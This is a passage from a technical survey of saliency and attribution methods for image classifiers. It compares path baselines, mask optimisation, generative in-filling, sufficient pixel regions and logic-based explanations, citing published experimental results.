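Kavak and Wachinger ran their experiments on photographs from ImageNet and from collections of pets and flowers. They used two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a transformer, and two generators, PixelDiT and a diffusion model from OpenAI. They compared 15 methods on nine measures, including insertion and deletion scores, agreement with the object's outline or bounding box, and whether the map changes with the class. Each row of the table is for a change to one part of a method and shows how many of 48 statistical tests had each outcome.

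| Change | Generator | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten the path, keep both ends | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straighten the path, keep both ends | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Swap baselines between images, on straight lines | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Swap baselines between images, on straight lines | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Use random noise and a straight line instead of the generator | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
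| Use random noise and a straight line instead of the generator | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Average over 16 noise baselines instead of 16 random paths | None | 40 | 7 | 1 |

The choice of baseline had a large effect. Integrated Gradients with a black image averaged 0.264 on deletion and 0.277 on insertion. Using a single noise image instead, still with a straight path, gave 0.127 and 0.347, slightly better than PixelDiT's curved path at 0.136 and 0.335. Averaging over 16 noise images gave 0.090 and 0.458, the best of all the methods on both metrics.

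Kavak and Wachinger conclude that attributions do not need generated paths, and that the generators were mostly a compute-intensive way to sample noise. The evidence is strong for the diffusion model. For PixelDiT, straightening the path hurt slightly more often than it helped, though six of the 13 losses were on a single measure. The tests may also somewhat favour noise baselines, because they replace removed pixels with the average colour of the training images. For ImageNet, that colour is close to mid-grey, which is also the centre of the noise but far from a black baseline.

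### What this implies for attack paths

The same confusion of causes affects all three attack methods. Their papers compare them with Integrated Gradients from a black image, so the baseline, the path and the number of gradients averaged all change together. AGI's insertion score on Inception-v3 rose from 0.408 with one false class to 0.561 with 20, as one would expect if most of the improvement came from averaging over baselines. But the attack on each false class also follows its own path, so the rise could be due to the baselines or the paths.

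In the two-pixel example, $x_2$ can also get credit along a straight path if the path starts from another point on the decision boundary, such as $(0, 0.5)$. On the line from there to the image, $x_2$ is the larger pixel for the first five sixths of the way, and the attributions are about $(0.17, 0.33)$. Averaging over several baselines can therefore give $x_2$ credit even if every path is straight.

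Kavak and Wachinger tested 15 methods, but none that use attack paths, such as AGI, MFABA or AttEXplore. They only quote a result for AGI from another paper, in which AGI and the two other methods quoted scored close to zero on one measure of faithfulness. Kavak and Wachinger's own finding may not apply to attack paths, because a generator produces its curve without using the classifier, while an attack follows the classifier's gradients. One way to test this is to keep AGI's adversarial examples and replace its paths with straight lines. Pan and colleagues did this for a few images and found that the straight lines scattered the high attributions more widely, but they judged the maps by eye and reported no scores.

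## Masking the smallest region that removes class confidence

An attack can change any pixel in either direction, so it usually ends with a picture that looks just like the original. Deletion can only move a pixel from its own value towards a baseline. The aim is to find the smallest part of the goldfinch photograph that must be removed before the network stops recognising the bird.

### The deletion problem

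Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for this region by optimising a mask. The mask has a value $m_u$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel $u$, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with the baseline image $\tilde{x}$. The masked image is

$$\Phi(x, m) = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \tilde{x}$$

The baseline can be a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. For blur, the mask sets the width of the blur at each pixel, which has a similar effect. The best mask minimises

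$$\lambda_1 \sum_u (1 - m_u) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m_u \rVert_\beta^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\,p_c(\Phi(x_\tau, m))\,\big]$$

The first term grows with the deleted area. The second measures the mask's roughness, where $\nabla m_u$ is the difference between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi set $\beta$ to 3, so a jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to this term, while ten steps of 0.1 add 0.01 in total. The third term is the class confidence after masking, averaged over random shifts $\tau$ of up to three pixels so that the mask cannot depend on exact alignment with the image.

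The search starts with a central disc just large enough to remove nearly all the confidence that blurring the whole image would remove. Backpropagation gives the slope of the sum with respect to each mask value, and Adam, a standard gradient-descent algorithm, uses these slopes to adjust the mask. The program optimises only 28 by 28 values and enlarges them to the size of the photograph. The mask after 300 steps is the explanation. The method uses gradients, as a gradient saliency map does, but computes them at hundreds of partly masked images.

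In the two-pixel example, suppose the baseline is black and the objective uses the score instead of the confidence, with no roughness penalty. If $\lambda_1$ is below about 0.47, the best mask deletes both pixels, including $x_2$, even though its gradient is zero. If $\lambda_1$ is between 0.47 and 1, the best mask only darkens $x_1$ to 0.9. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1, it deletes nothing.

The map therefore depends on a weight that the user chooses. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that confidence, area and roughness have no common unit, so a particular balance between them has no clear meaning. They instead fix the area, for example at 5% or 20% of the image, and look for the most effective mask of that size. To enforce the area, they sort the mask values and penalise any difference from a list with the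 right proportion of zeros and ones. They also construct the mask so that it cannot change abruptly from pixel to pixel. In their experiments, they mostly search for small regions that are enough for the prediction, but the same constraints work when searching for regions to delete.

### Comparisons with gradient saliency

Fong and Vedaldi point out that the gradient of a linear classifier is the same for every image. In the three-pixel example, the gradient is highest for pixel $a$ even if $a$ is already black. A mask avoids this mistake because replacing a black pixel with a black baseline changes nothing.

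In their main quantitative test, they draw the tightest box around each map's highlighted region, blur the box and measure how confident GoogLeNet, an early deep photo classifier, remains in the class. On average, their masks needed the smallest boxes to reduce this confidence by 80, 90, 95 or 99%. The test favours their method, because they optimised the masks for the same network and the same blur.

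In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each by hand and found that blurring the spoon lowered the confidence more than blurring the jar. Many of the training photographs for that label seemed to contain spoons. In a picture of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the confidence from 0.717 to 0.850.

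The masks had only a small advantage over gradient saliency when compared with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. With one way of thresholding the maps, the error in locating the object was 44.0% for the masks and 46.0% for the gradient. With another, the gradient did better, at 41.7% against 43.2% for the masks. In the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest point falls on the object, the masks scored 37.5% and the gradient 36.4%, while always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 27.9%. Fong and Vedaldi did not expect to do well here, since the smallest region that matters may be a dog's face rather than the whole dog.

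The fixed-area masks did better. With VGG16, another standard network, they scored 51.5% in the pointing game on a collection of everyday scenes, compared with 37.7% for the gradient. The masks also changed markedly when Fong and colleagues randomised the network's weights, as an explanation of that network should.

### I-GOS

Gradient descent can stop at a mask that only a large change would improve. Saturation is one cause. Take the earlier function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0. The masked input is $2m$, so the output stays at 1 until $m$ falls below 0.5. At $m = 1$ the output has zero slope and the area term favours keeping the pixel, so gradient descent keeps it, even though deleting it would lower the output to 0.

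Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, introduced a method called I-GOS that looks further ahead. It replaces the gradient of the class output $f_c$ by an average over masks between the current one and complete deletion:

$$\nabla^{IG} f_c(m) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial f_c\big(\Phi(x, \tfrac{s}{S}\, m)\big)}{\partial m}$$

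I-GOS uses 20 points for the average. In the example, the averaged slope at $m = 1$ is about 0.25, so the descent starts and deletes the pixel for any $\lambda_1$ below that. The area and roughness terms keep their ordinary gradients. Because each average takes a lot of computation, I-GOS starts with a long step and shortens it until the objective falls enough. It needs at most 15 steps, and took 6 seconds per image with ResNet-50, compared with 17 for the original method.

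The most direct evidence that I-GOS finds better optima is that it reaches lower values of the objective. Qi and colleagues ran both methods on 28-by-28 masks with three penalty settings, and I-GOS reached a lower value each time, for example 0.224 instead of 0.335. They could not prove that I-GOS converges, and it still sometimes stopped at a local optimum.

They also measured deletion and insertion scores on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The table is for full-resolution maps. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the network's output.

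| Method | VGG19, deletion | VGG19, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.066 | 0.255 | 0.091 | 0.292 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.514 | 0.120 | 0.564 |
| Mask of Fong and Vedaldi | 0.048 | 0.416 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.042 | 0.585 |

I-GOS has the best value in every column. Its largest lead over Integrated Gradients is on insertion, which the mask does not directly optimise.

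### What replaces the deleted pixels

Deletion works only if the fill, the content that replaces the deleted pixels, is not itself evidence for the class. In the two-pixel example, a grey baseline of 0.6 would make deletion useless, because every masked image would still score at least 0.1.

In practice, blurring an object does not always stop a network from recognising it. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, outlined the bird in 1,000 photographs and replaced it in several ways. The network recognised 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it made grey and 4.4% with it replaced by noise. In a separate set of 2,000 photographs, blurring the entire picture as strongly as Fong and Vedaldi did left an average confidence of 0.32.

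Grey and noise remove more of the object, but they also add something new to the picture. When Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out parts of the background in a photograph of a freight car, leaving the car visible, the confidence in "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.003. They also found that the network labelled about a fifth of 100,000 partly grey images generated by LIME as "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a ruffled mushroom. A drop in confidence can therefore come from removing evidence for the original class or from adding evidence for another, such as "jigsaw puzzle".

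### Filling the hole with a generative model

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, ask what the classifier would predict if it had not seen the region $r$. In principle, the answer averages over everything that could plausibly have been there, given the rest of the image $x_{\setminus r}$:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

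The FIDO method approximates the plausible contents of a masked region with an in-filling model, a network that paints missing parts of photographs. FIDO learns a probability of keeping each pixel. At each step, it draws masks from these probabilities, uses the in-filling model to paint the dropped pixels, and adjusts the probabilities based on the classifier's output. Processing one image takes about a minute.

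Chang and colleagues mostly looked for small regions that preserve the prediction, because their deletion maps contained more artefacts. They tested six fills on 50,000 photographs with the saliency metric, which crops the image to the highlighted region, enlarges the crop, and subtracts the logarithm of the class confidence from the logarithm of the crop's relative area. Lower scores are better, because a good map gives a small crop that the network still recognises. FIDO scored −0.021 with its strongest in-filling model, 0.433 with a weaker one, 0.766 with blur and 0.836 with grey. The gradient scored 0.577. A plain box in the middle of the image scored 0.414, and FIDO beat it only with the strongest model. That model also gave the worst localisation error of the six fills, 57.0% compared with 53.1% for grey, partly because its regions were much smaller than the objects.

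Agarwal and Nguyen used the same in-filling model for deletion. They first simplified Fong and Vedaldi's method by dropping the penalties. Their version starts with an intact image, deletes the two mask cells with the largest gradients at each step, and stops when the confidence falls to chance. They also tried in-filling with LIME, which normally greys out segments of the image.

| Method | Fill | Localisation error | Deletion score |
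|---|---|---|---|
| Mask of Fong and Vedaldi | Blur | 29.4% | 0.165 |
| Simplified mask | Blur | 24.4% | 0.153 |
| Simplified mask | In-filling model | 24.0% | 0.131 |
| LIME | Grey | 28.1% | 0.136 |
| LIME | In-filling model | 26.6% | 0.117 |
| FIDO | In-filling model | 27.9% | 0.164 |

In-filling improved both methods on both measures, but for the mask, almost all of the improvement in localisation came from the simplification. In-filling accounted for more of the improvement in the deletion score. The researchers calculated that score with grey pixels, so the test did not use the same fill as the optimisation.

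More recent methods mostly use diffusion models for in-filling, according to *Activation-Deactivation* (2025). *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports that LIME with photorealistic in-filling scored better on saliency metrics than either version of LIME in the table.

### Does the explanation depend on the in-filling model?

FIDO's maps change with the model that fills the holes, as the spread of its scores shows. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that in-filling quality limits the method. Agarwal and Nguyen found that the in-filling model they shared with FIDO could replace a bird with plausible background, but copied feathers and beaks into the background when it had to fill in the area around a bird. A model that works for deletion can therefore be unsuitable for finding regions that preserve a prediction.

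In-filling, even with a perfect model, measures what a region adds to the rest of the picture, while a black or grey fill tests what happens without the region. If part of the goldfinch's wing is masked, the in-filling model can reconstruct it from the rest of the bird. The classifier's confidence then barely falls, and the wing gets little credit even if the classifier relies on it. In the two-pixel example, an in-filling model that has learned that bright patches come in pairs would replace $x_1$ with something close to 0.9.

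A model that deletes the whole bird must fill the space with something else. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, note that natural content inevitably adds evidence for some other class. They varied the fill, the number and shape of the deleted segments, and the classifier, and measured how much confidence in the original class remained after random deletions. The fill caused the largest variation, 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments and 0.055 for the classifier. The fill also changed which explanation method appeared best. When they deleted the most important segments first, Integrated Gradients ranked first of three methods with a fill from training photographs and last with a fill from a diffusion model.

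Filling a masked region with an image generator is especially problematic when the classifier detects AI-generated images. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes how such detectors use faint traces that generators leave. The filled region would therefore add the evidence the detector relies on.

One check is to repeat the analysis with a different in-filling model. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from scenes to see which ones mattered to 19 vision-language models, and its main findings held when a different kind of generator filled the gaps. That supports conclusions averaged over many pictures, but it does not show that the explanation of any single picture would stay the same.

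### Masks that act as adversarial patterns

A mask can also lower the confidence through its own shape. When Fong and Vedaldi tried to suppress the top five predictions for a photograph of a cup, the mask had fine swirls along the rim. In another photograph, the mask should have deleted a pole but instead added sharp shapes to the sky. The optimiser had found an adversarial example made from pieces of the original and the baseline. Chang and colleagues explain that deletion is so prone to this because it succeeds whenever the picture gains evidence for any of the other 999 classes.

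The roughness term, the random shifts and the coarse mask are all meant to prevent such patterns. Qi and colleagues tested some of these measures by removing them from I-GOS. Without the roughness term, the deletion score for VGG19 improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, but the insertion score fell from 0.525 to 0.371. The mask lowered the confidence slightly more but was worse at finding pixels from which the network could recognise the object. I-GOS also adds noise to the image during optimisation. Removing the noise lowered the insertion score from 0.525 to 0.419 at full resolution, but only from 0.570 to 0.563 for a 28-by-28 mask, which is already too coarse for most fine patterns.

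### One smooth contour

Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, restrict the mask much further. They optimise a single closed outline around a centre, and give its radius in each direction $\theta$ as a sum of a few waves:

$$r(\theta) = r_0 + s \tanh\Big(\text{Re} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, e^{ik\theta}\Big)$$

Here $r_0$ is the radius of the starting circle, the complex numbers $w_k$ set the size and position of each wave, and $s$ limits how far the outline can depart from the circle. With $K = 5$, the centre, the radius and the waves amount to 13 numbers, compared with 784 for a 28-by-28 mask. The region is star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from the centre to any point of it stays inside. A pixel at distance $\rho$ from the centre has the mask value

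$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau(\rho - r(\theta))}}$$

which is close to 1 inside the outline and close to 0 outside. The sharpness $\tau$ rises from 1 to 100 during the search, so the edge starts out soft enough to provide useful gradients everywhere and ends up almost binary.

The objective combines deletion with preservation. If $e_o$, $e_p$ and $e_d$ are the network's features for the original image, for the image with only the region kept, and for the image with the region blurred, the method minimises

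$$-\cos(e_p, e_o) + \cos(e_d, e_o) + \lambda_a\,\text{area} + \lambda_r \sum_k k^2 |w_k|^2$$

The last term penalizes high-frequency waves, which keeps the outline smooth. The weight on area increases as the preserved features approach the original ones. The objective compares features instead of class confidence, so it also works for networks without class labels. However, a region can affect the features without affecting the predicted class.

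Karimzadeh and colleagues tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 everyday scenes from the COCO collection. They used a ResNet-50 and DINO, a transformer trained without labels. The table gives the share of positive attribution that falls inside the annotated object or box.

| Network and images | Integrated Gradients | Fixed-area mask | Contour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.632 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
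| DINO, ImageNet | 0.637 | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 0.423 | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| DINO, COCO | 0.484 | 0.538 | 0.652 |

The contour beats Integrated Gradients in every row and the fixed-area mask in three. But a compact blob tends to score well on this measure, because most objects are also compact. The evidence that the contours reflect what the network uses is much weaker. Another measure tests whether the output falls when highly attributed regions disappear. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the contour scored 0.050 on this test, below Integrated Gradients at 0.070 and the fixed-area mask at 0.091. For DINO, the paper's main results give 0.045, while its appendix gives −0.033 with a confidence interval that includes zero.

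The search settled on the same object from each of nine starting points in one image. The contour cannot form swirls or scattered dots, which rules out the most obvious adversarial masks but also some correct explanations. For example, one contour cannot cover the goldfinch's breast and a separate thistle head without including what lies between them. The method can optimise several contours at once, but the user has to choose how many, and long thin objects remain difficult. Each image takes about 9 seconds, compared with 6 for the fixed-area mask and 0.1 for Integrated Gradients.

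### Judging a mask by the score it optimises

A deletion mask comes from a search for pixels whose removal lowers the class confidence, and the deletion score measures the same drop. A good score therefore shows that the search succeeded, but not whether it found the bird or an adversarial pattern. Qi and colleagues recognise this and also require good insertion scores. The test without the roughness term shows that this is a useful safeguard, but they use the same blurred baseline for the optimisation and both scores, so a mask that exploits the blur can still improve its scores.

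Testing a mask with fills other than the one used to create it is stricter. Fong and Vedaldi turned their blur-based masks into simple binary shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs with blur, grey and noise. The confidence fell quickly with all three, so the masks did not depend entirely on the blur. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) presents ROAD, an evaluation method that fills missing pixels by interpolating from their neighbours and adding noise. Its developers also tried a generative model, but it produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing.

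Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, applied both kinds of test to older mask methods on a vision transformer. When they removed the least important pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, confidence stayed higher with iGOS++, a successor to I-GOS, than with Integrated Gradients (59.3 against 54.0). When they kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled the rest as in ROAD, the order reversed. iGOS++ scored 42.8%, Integrated Gradients scored 51.0%, and the fixed-area masks fell to 23.7%. Their own method did best on both tests, but it optimises masks to preserve the output, which is close to what both tests measure.

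Blücher and colleagues propose measuring the gap between two curves, one for removing the least important pixels first and one for removing the most important first. This measure ranked explanation methods consistently across 40 ways of deleting pixels. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that innocent-looking changes to evaluation settings can greatly alter the results, and recommends ranking explanation methods across many settings.

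Maps must also be compared with random ones, because *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that scattered deletions can lower the confidence by isolating pixels. Kuturin and colleagues made this comparison for two detectors of AI-generated images. On the first, which classified almost every edited photograph as real, no map did measurably better than a random one. On the second, 12 of 17 maps did measurably better than random for edited photographs and 8 did for fully generated ones, and maps based on altering the image performed best.

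## Regions that are enough for a prediction and regions it needs

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines two target regions for a mask. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of an image that the classifier can still classify confidently when everything else is removed. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

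The sufficient region and the destroying region can differ greatly. In a photograph of several seals, the sufficient region was a small patch showing parts of one seal's face, which the classifier labelled "seal" with over 90% confidence. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover the evidence for every seal.

In the two-pixel example, either pixel is enough for the prediction, so both must be deleted to lose the class. If the score were $\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.5$ instead, the classifier would need both pixels, and deleting either would destroy the prediction. In the linear three-pixel example, pixel $a$ is both the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region.

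Dabkowski and Gal wanted one mask to do both jobs, so they minimised

$$\lambda_1\,\text{roughness}(m) + \lambda_2\,\text{area}(m) - \log p_c(\Phi(x, m)) + \lambda_3\, p_c(\Phi(x, 1-m))^{\lambda_4}$$

The third term rewards confidence when only the region remains, and the last penalises confidence when the region is removed. A network trained to predict such masks directly processed more than a hundred images a second. But a mask that satisfies both terms has to cover all the seals, so it cannot show that one seal would have been enough for the prediction.

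### Several sufficient regions in one photograph

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, show three different parts of a goldfinch photograph, each enough on its own for a standard network to recognise the bird with high confidence. To find out how common this is, they divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence when the rest of the picture was blacked out.

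Since 49 patches can form over 500 trillion sets, they used a beam search, which follows only a fixed number $w$ of candidates at a time:

1. Start with the $w$ patches that a saliency map ranks highest, each as a set of its own.
2. Extend every set in 15 ways, by adding one of the 15 highest-ranked patches that it does not yet contain.
3. Run the network on all the extended sets and keep the $w$ with the highest confidence.
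4. Repeat until the sets reach 90% of the original confidence.

For about 80% of the photographs, the search found a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, a fifth of the picture. Maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS gave a sufficient region that small for only about 50%. Blurring the rest of the picture instead of blacking it out made even smaller regions sufficient, perhaps because black patches create false edges. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses the same search with blur and irregular segments.

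Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sufficient regions per photograph if the regions share no patch, and 4.51 if they may share one. However, another table in the paper lists only one non-overlapping region for 79% of the photographs, which does not fit the 1.87 average.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, also count sufficient regions. They object that the beam search can accept a region in which another class scores higher, so they require the original label to score highest. Their program, MULTEX, moves a circular spotlight over the image, enlarges it until the classifier returns the label, and then removes the pixels that the label does not need. The number of sufficient regions depends heavily on the definition of "sufficient". With ResNet-50 on about 3,900 ImageNet photographs, 48% had at least two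 separate regions that each kept 90% of the confidence, and the share rose to 92% when each region only had to keep the label.

The extra regions can expose errors. In a photograph labelled "racket", two of the regions contained part of a tennis racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. A third contained part of the player's shorts and had a confidence of 0.25.

The network's design also matters. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) found that training transformers to imitate a convolutional network, the older standard design, made them more disjunctive. A network is disjunctive when any one of several regions is enough for its prediction.

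### What a single map leaves out

A map with one number per pixel cannot show that one region can replace another. Take the image $(1, 1)$ and a black baseline. For both $\max(x_1, x_2) - 0.5$ and $\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.5$, the Shapley value gives each pixel 0.5. Yet blackening $x_1$ keeps the class for the maximum and changes it for the minimum, so a reader cannot tell from the map alone whether the class will change. A mask that shows one sufficient region does not show that other regions would also be sufficient.

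Shitole and colleagues therefore replace the map with a structured attention graph. The graph has three sufficient regions at the top that overlap as little as possible. Each branch removes one more patch and shows the confidence that remains, until this falls below 40%. In a picture of a seashore that the network labelled "shopping cart", a fence alone gave 52% confidence, and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%.

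In a test of the graphs, 60 students saw ten photographs and predicted which of two partly covered versions of each the network would classify with more confidence. Students with a graph averaged 8.6 correct answers, compared with 5.4 for those with I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would give 5. The task suits the graphs, which list the network's confidence for similar partly covered images, and students could click on an answer to highlight the patches it shared with the graph. In a test with 40 more students, removing either the clicking or the branches lowered scores, though students using the graph without clicking still scored higher than those using heatmaps. The near-chance scores for the heatmaps are more telling, because predicting what happens when part of a picture is covered is a natural use for them.

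### Confidence from 5% of the pixels

People can usually see why a seal's face is enough for a classifier to predict "seal". In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that sets of pixels that mean nothing to people can also be enough for a prediction. They use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where such pixels act as strong evidence for a network's prediction.

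On the small CIFAR-10 images, the search tries masking each remaining pixel on its own and removes the one whose masking lowers the classifier's confidence least. It repeats this until no pixels are left, then restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, such as 99%.

For one ImageNet photograph, with 89,401 pixels, this would take about four billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues therefore wrote a batched version. It computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, deletes the 100 pixels whose removal should lower the confidence least, and recalculates the gradient. The batched version takes one to two minutes for 32 photographs. The program checks each final set on the network, so the set is always sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

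The CIFAR-10 networks remained as accurate and confident with 95% of each picture masked. The table gives results for one of them, ResNet18.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

For the three network designs tested, the average confidence in the predicted class was 0.012 to 0.035 higher on the selected pixels than on the full pictures. Four people who tried to classify the selected pixels got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence.

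### A fault of the explanation or a fact about the model

These pixel sets may be products of the search. A mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data, and a search that can choose any combination of pixels may find an adversarial pattern, as mask optimisation sometimes does. The sets also transfer poorly between models. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them.

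Carter and colleagues reply that the pixels come unaltered from real pictures, and that new networks can learn the classes from those pixels alone. They conclude that the pixel sets contain real statistical patterns in the dataset, which accurate networks can use.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ResNet18 selected the pixels to support its own prediction, and their arrangement may reveal that prediction. A smaller network, ResNet20, reached 92.5% accuracy when trained and tested on full pictures, but 94.9% when trained and tested on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected. This improvement is hard to explain unless the selection itself revealed ResNet18's prediction. Random pixels cannot reveal it, so the 51.3% accuracy they allow shows that sparse pixels do contain real information, though much less than the selected sets suggest.

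On ImageNet, the pixels clustered near the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on backgrounds. But the clustering may come partly from the gradient-based search, which also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10. The slower search did not favour them on the same dataset with the same ResNet18.

Anyone can confirm the high confidence by running the network on the masked picture, but this does not show that the network relied on those pixels alone when it classified the full picture. In the two-pixel example, $x_2$ is sufficient, but the score of the full image comes from $x_1$. The result still matters in practice because it shows that a network can be confident even when no recognisable object is present. Hiding random pixels during training can reduce the problem somewhat. When Carter and colleagues did this, ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted pictures rose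 from 75.1% to 80.4%, while its accuracy on clean ones fell by one point.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete pixel sets

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, divide an image by how its pixels contribute to the prediction. They use a theory of causation that defines causes by interventions, which here means masking pixels. A set of pixels is "minimal" if none of them can be left out, even if a different set is smaller.

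- A sufficient set is a minimal set that receives the original label when all other pixels are masked.
- A necessary set is a minimal set whose masking changes the label.
- A complete set does both, and no smaller part of it does both. Users can also require it to keep a share $\delta$ of the original confidence.
- Adjustment pixels are the ones to add to a complete set so that its confidence equals that of the whole image.

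In the three-pixel example, $a$ is a complete set. It has a score of 1 on its own, and without it the classifier no longer predicts the class. But a score of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, compared with 0.88 for the full image. Adding $b$ restores the full image's score of 2, so $b$ is an adjustment pixel, and $c$ has no effect.

Deciding whether a given set meets any of these definitions is intractable in general, so Kelly and Chockler use an approximation that ranks pixels by responsibility. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) defines a pixel's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. In the two-pixel example, both pixels have a responsibility of 1. If the example used the minimum instead of the maximum, both would have 1/2. Responsibility therefore distinguishes two cases that the Shapley value may not, but it doesn't show which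 pixels belong together.

The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with two pictures, a blank one and the original.
2. Take the pixels in order of responsibility. Copy each into the blank picture and mask it in the original.
3. Stop when the first picture has the original label with enough confidence and the second has a different label. The copied pixels form the complete set.
4. Add further pixels until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. If it is too low, add pixels with high responsibility, and if it is too high, add pixels with little or none.

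Across three networks and three collections of photographs, a sufficient set covered about 4% of the image on average, while matching the original confidence required about 53%. The 53% is partly due to the strict matching rule and the fixed order in which the algorithm adds pixels. With LIME's ranking instead, the sufficient set covered 14% of the image and matching the confidence required 54%. The whole procedure took about 6 seconds per image with ResNet-50.

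A classifier can keep the same label while its confidence changes greatly, as ResNet-50 did with a picture of a washbasin. It labelled the full picture correctly with a confidence of 0.6. A very small sufficient set kept the label at a confidence of only 0.04, while the complete set reached 0.757. Adding the adjustment pixels lowered the confidence to 0.6, although the network also labelled those pixels "washbasin" when given them alone.

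Kelly and Chockler also found that showing more of an image can change the prediction. One set of pixels was enough for "ladybug", but adding a few more from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The classifier labeled the full photograph "ladybug" again. Shitole and colleagues had called it reasonable to assume that revealing more patches never lowers the confidence. Without that assumption, a region that is enough for a prediction on a blank background may not be enough when other parts of the image are visible.

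### Guaranteeing the class and guaranteeing the confidence

Logic-based methods set a much stricter standard. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other inputs take. *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifying three-dimensional point clouds, notes that querying the model cannot prove this guarantee, because there are infinitely many values to try. The proof requires access to the model's internal rules.

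Even this guarantee covers only the predicted class. In the three-pixel example, fixing $a$ at 1 keeps the predicted class the same because the score cannot fall below 1, but the confidence can still fall from 0.88 to 0.73.

Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, calculate the lowest confidence that each explanation allows. They start with every input fixed, then free the inputs one at a time. For an ordinary abductive explanation, a solver checks whether any values of the freed inputs would change the class. In their version, the solver finds the score closest to the decision boundary, and an input stays free only if that score meets a chosen threshold. Fixing more inputs can never weaken this guarantee, because it only reduces the number of cases covered, so the ladybug problem cannot arise.

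The table shows averages for positive-class examples in four datasets. The threshold was 75% of each example's original score. The numbers in brackets are the inputs the explanation fixes.

| Dataset | Number of inputs | Original confidence | Guaranteed by an ordinary explanation | Guaranteed with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 0.84 | 0.59 (3.5) | 0.81 (5.3) |
| Adult | 14 | 0.87 | 0.58 (4.9) | 0.84 (6.7) |
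| Mushroom | 22 | 0.99 | 0.62 (3.3) | 0.99 (8.0) |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.92 | 0.52 (13.3) | 0.89 (19.1) |

For Spambase, an ordinary explanation guarantees little more than 0.5, the threshold at which the class would change. A stronger guarantee usually requires more inputs, but between 1% and 34% of examples, depending on the dataset and class, had another explanation of the same size with a better guarantee.

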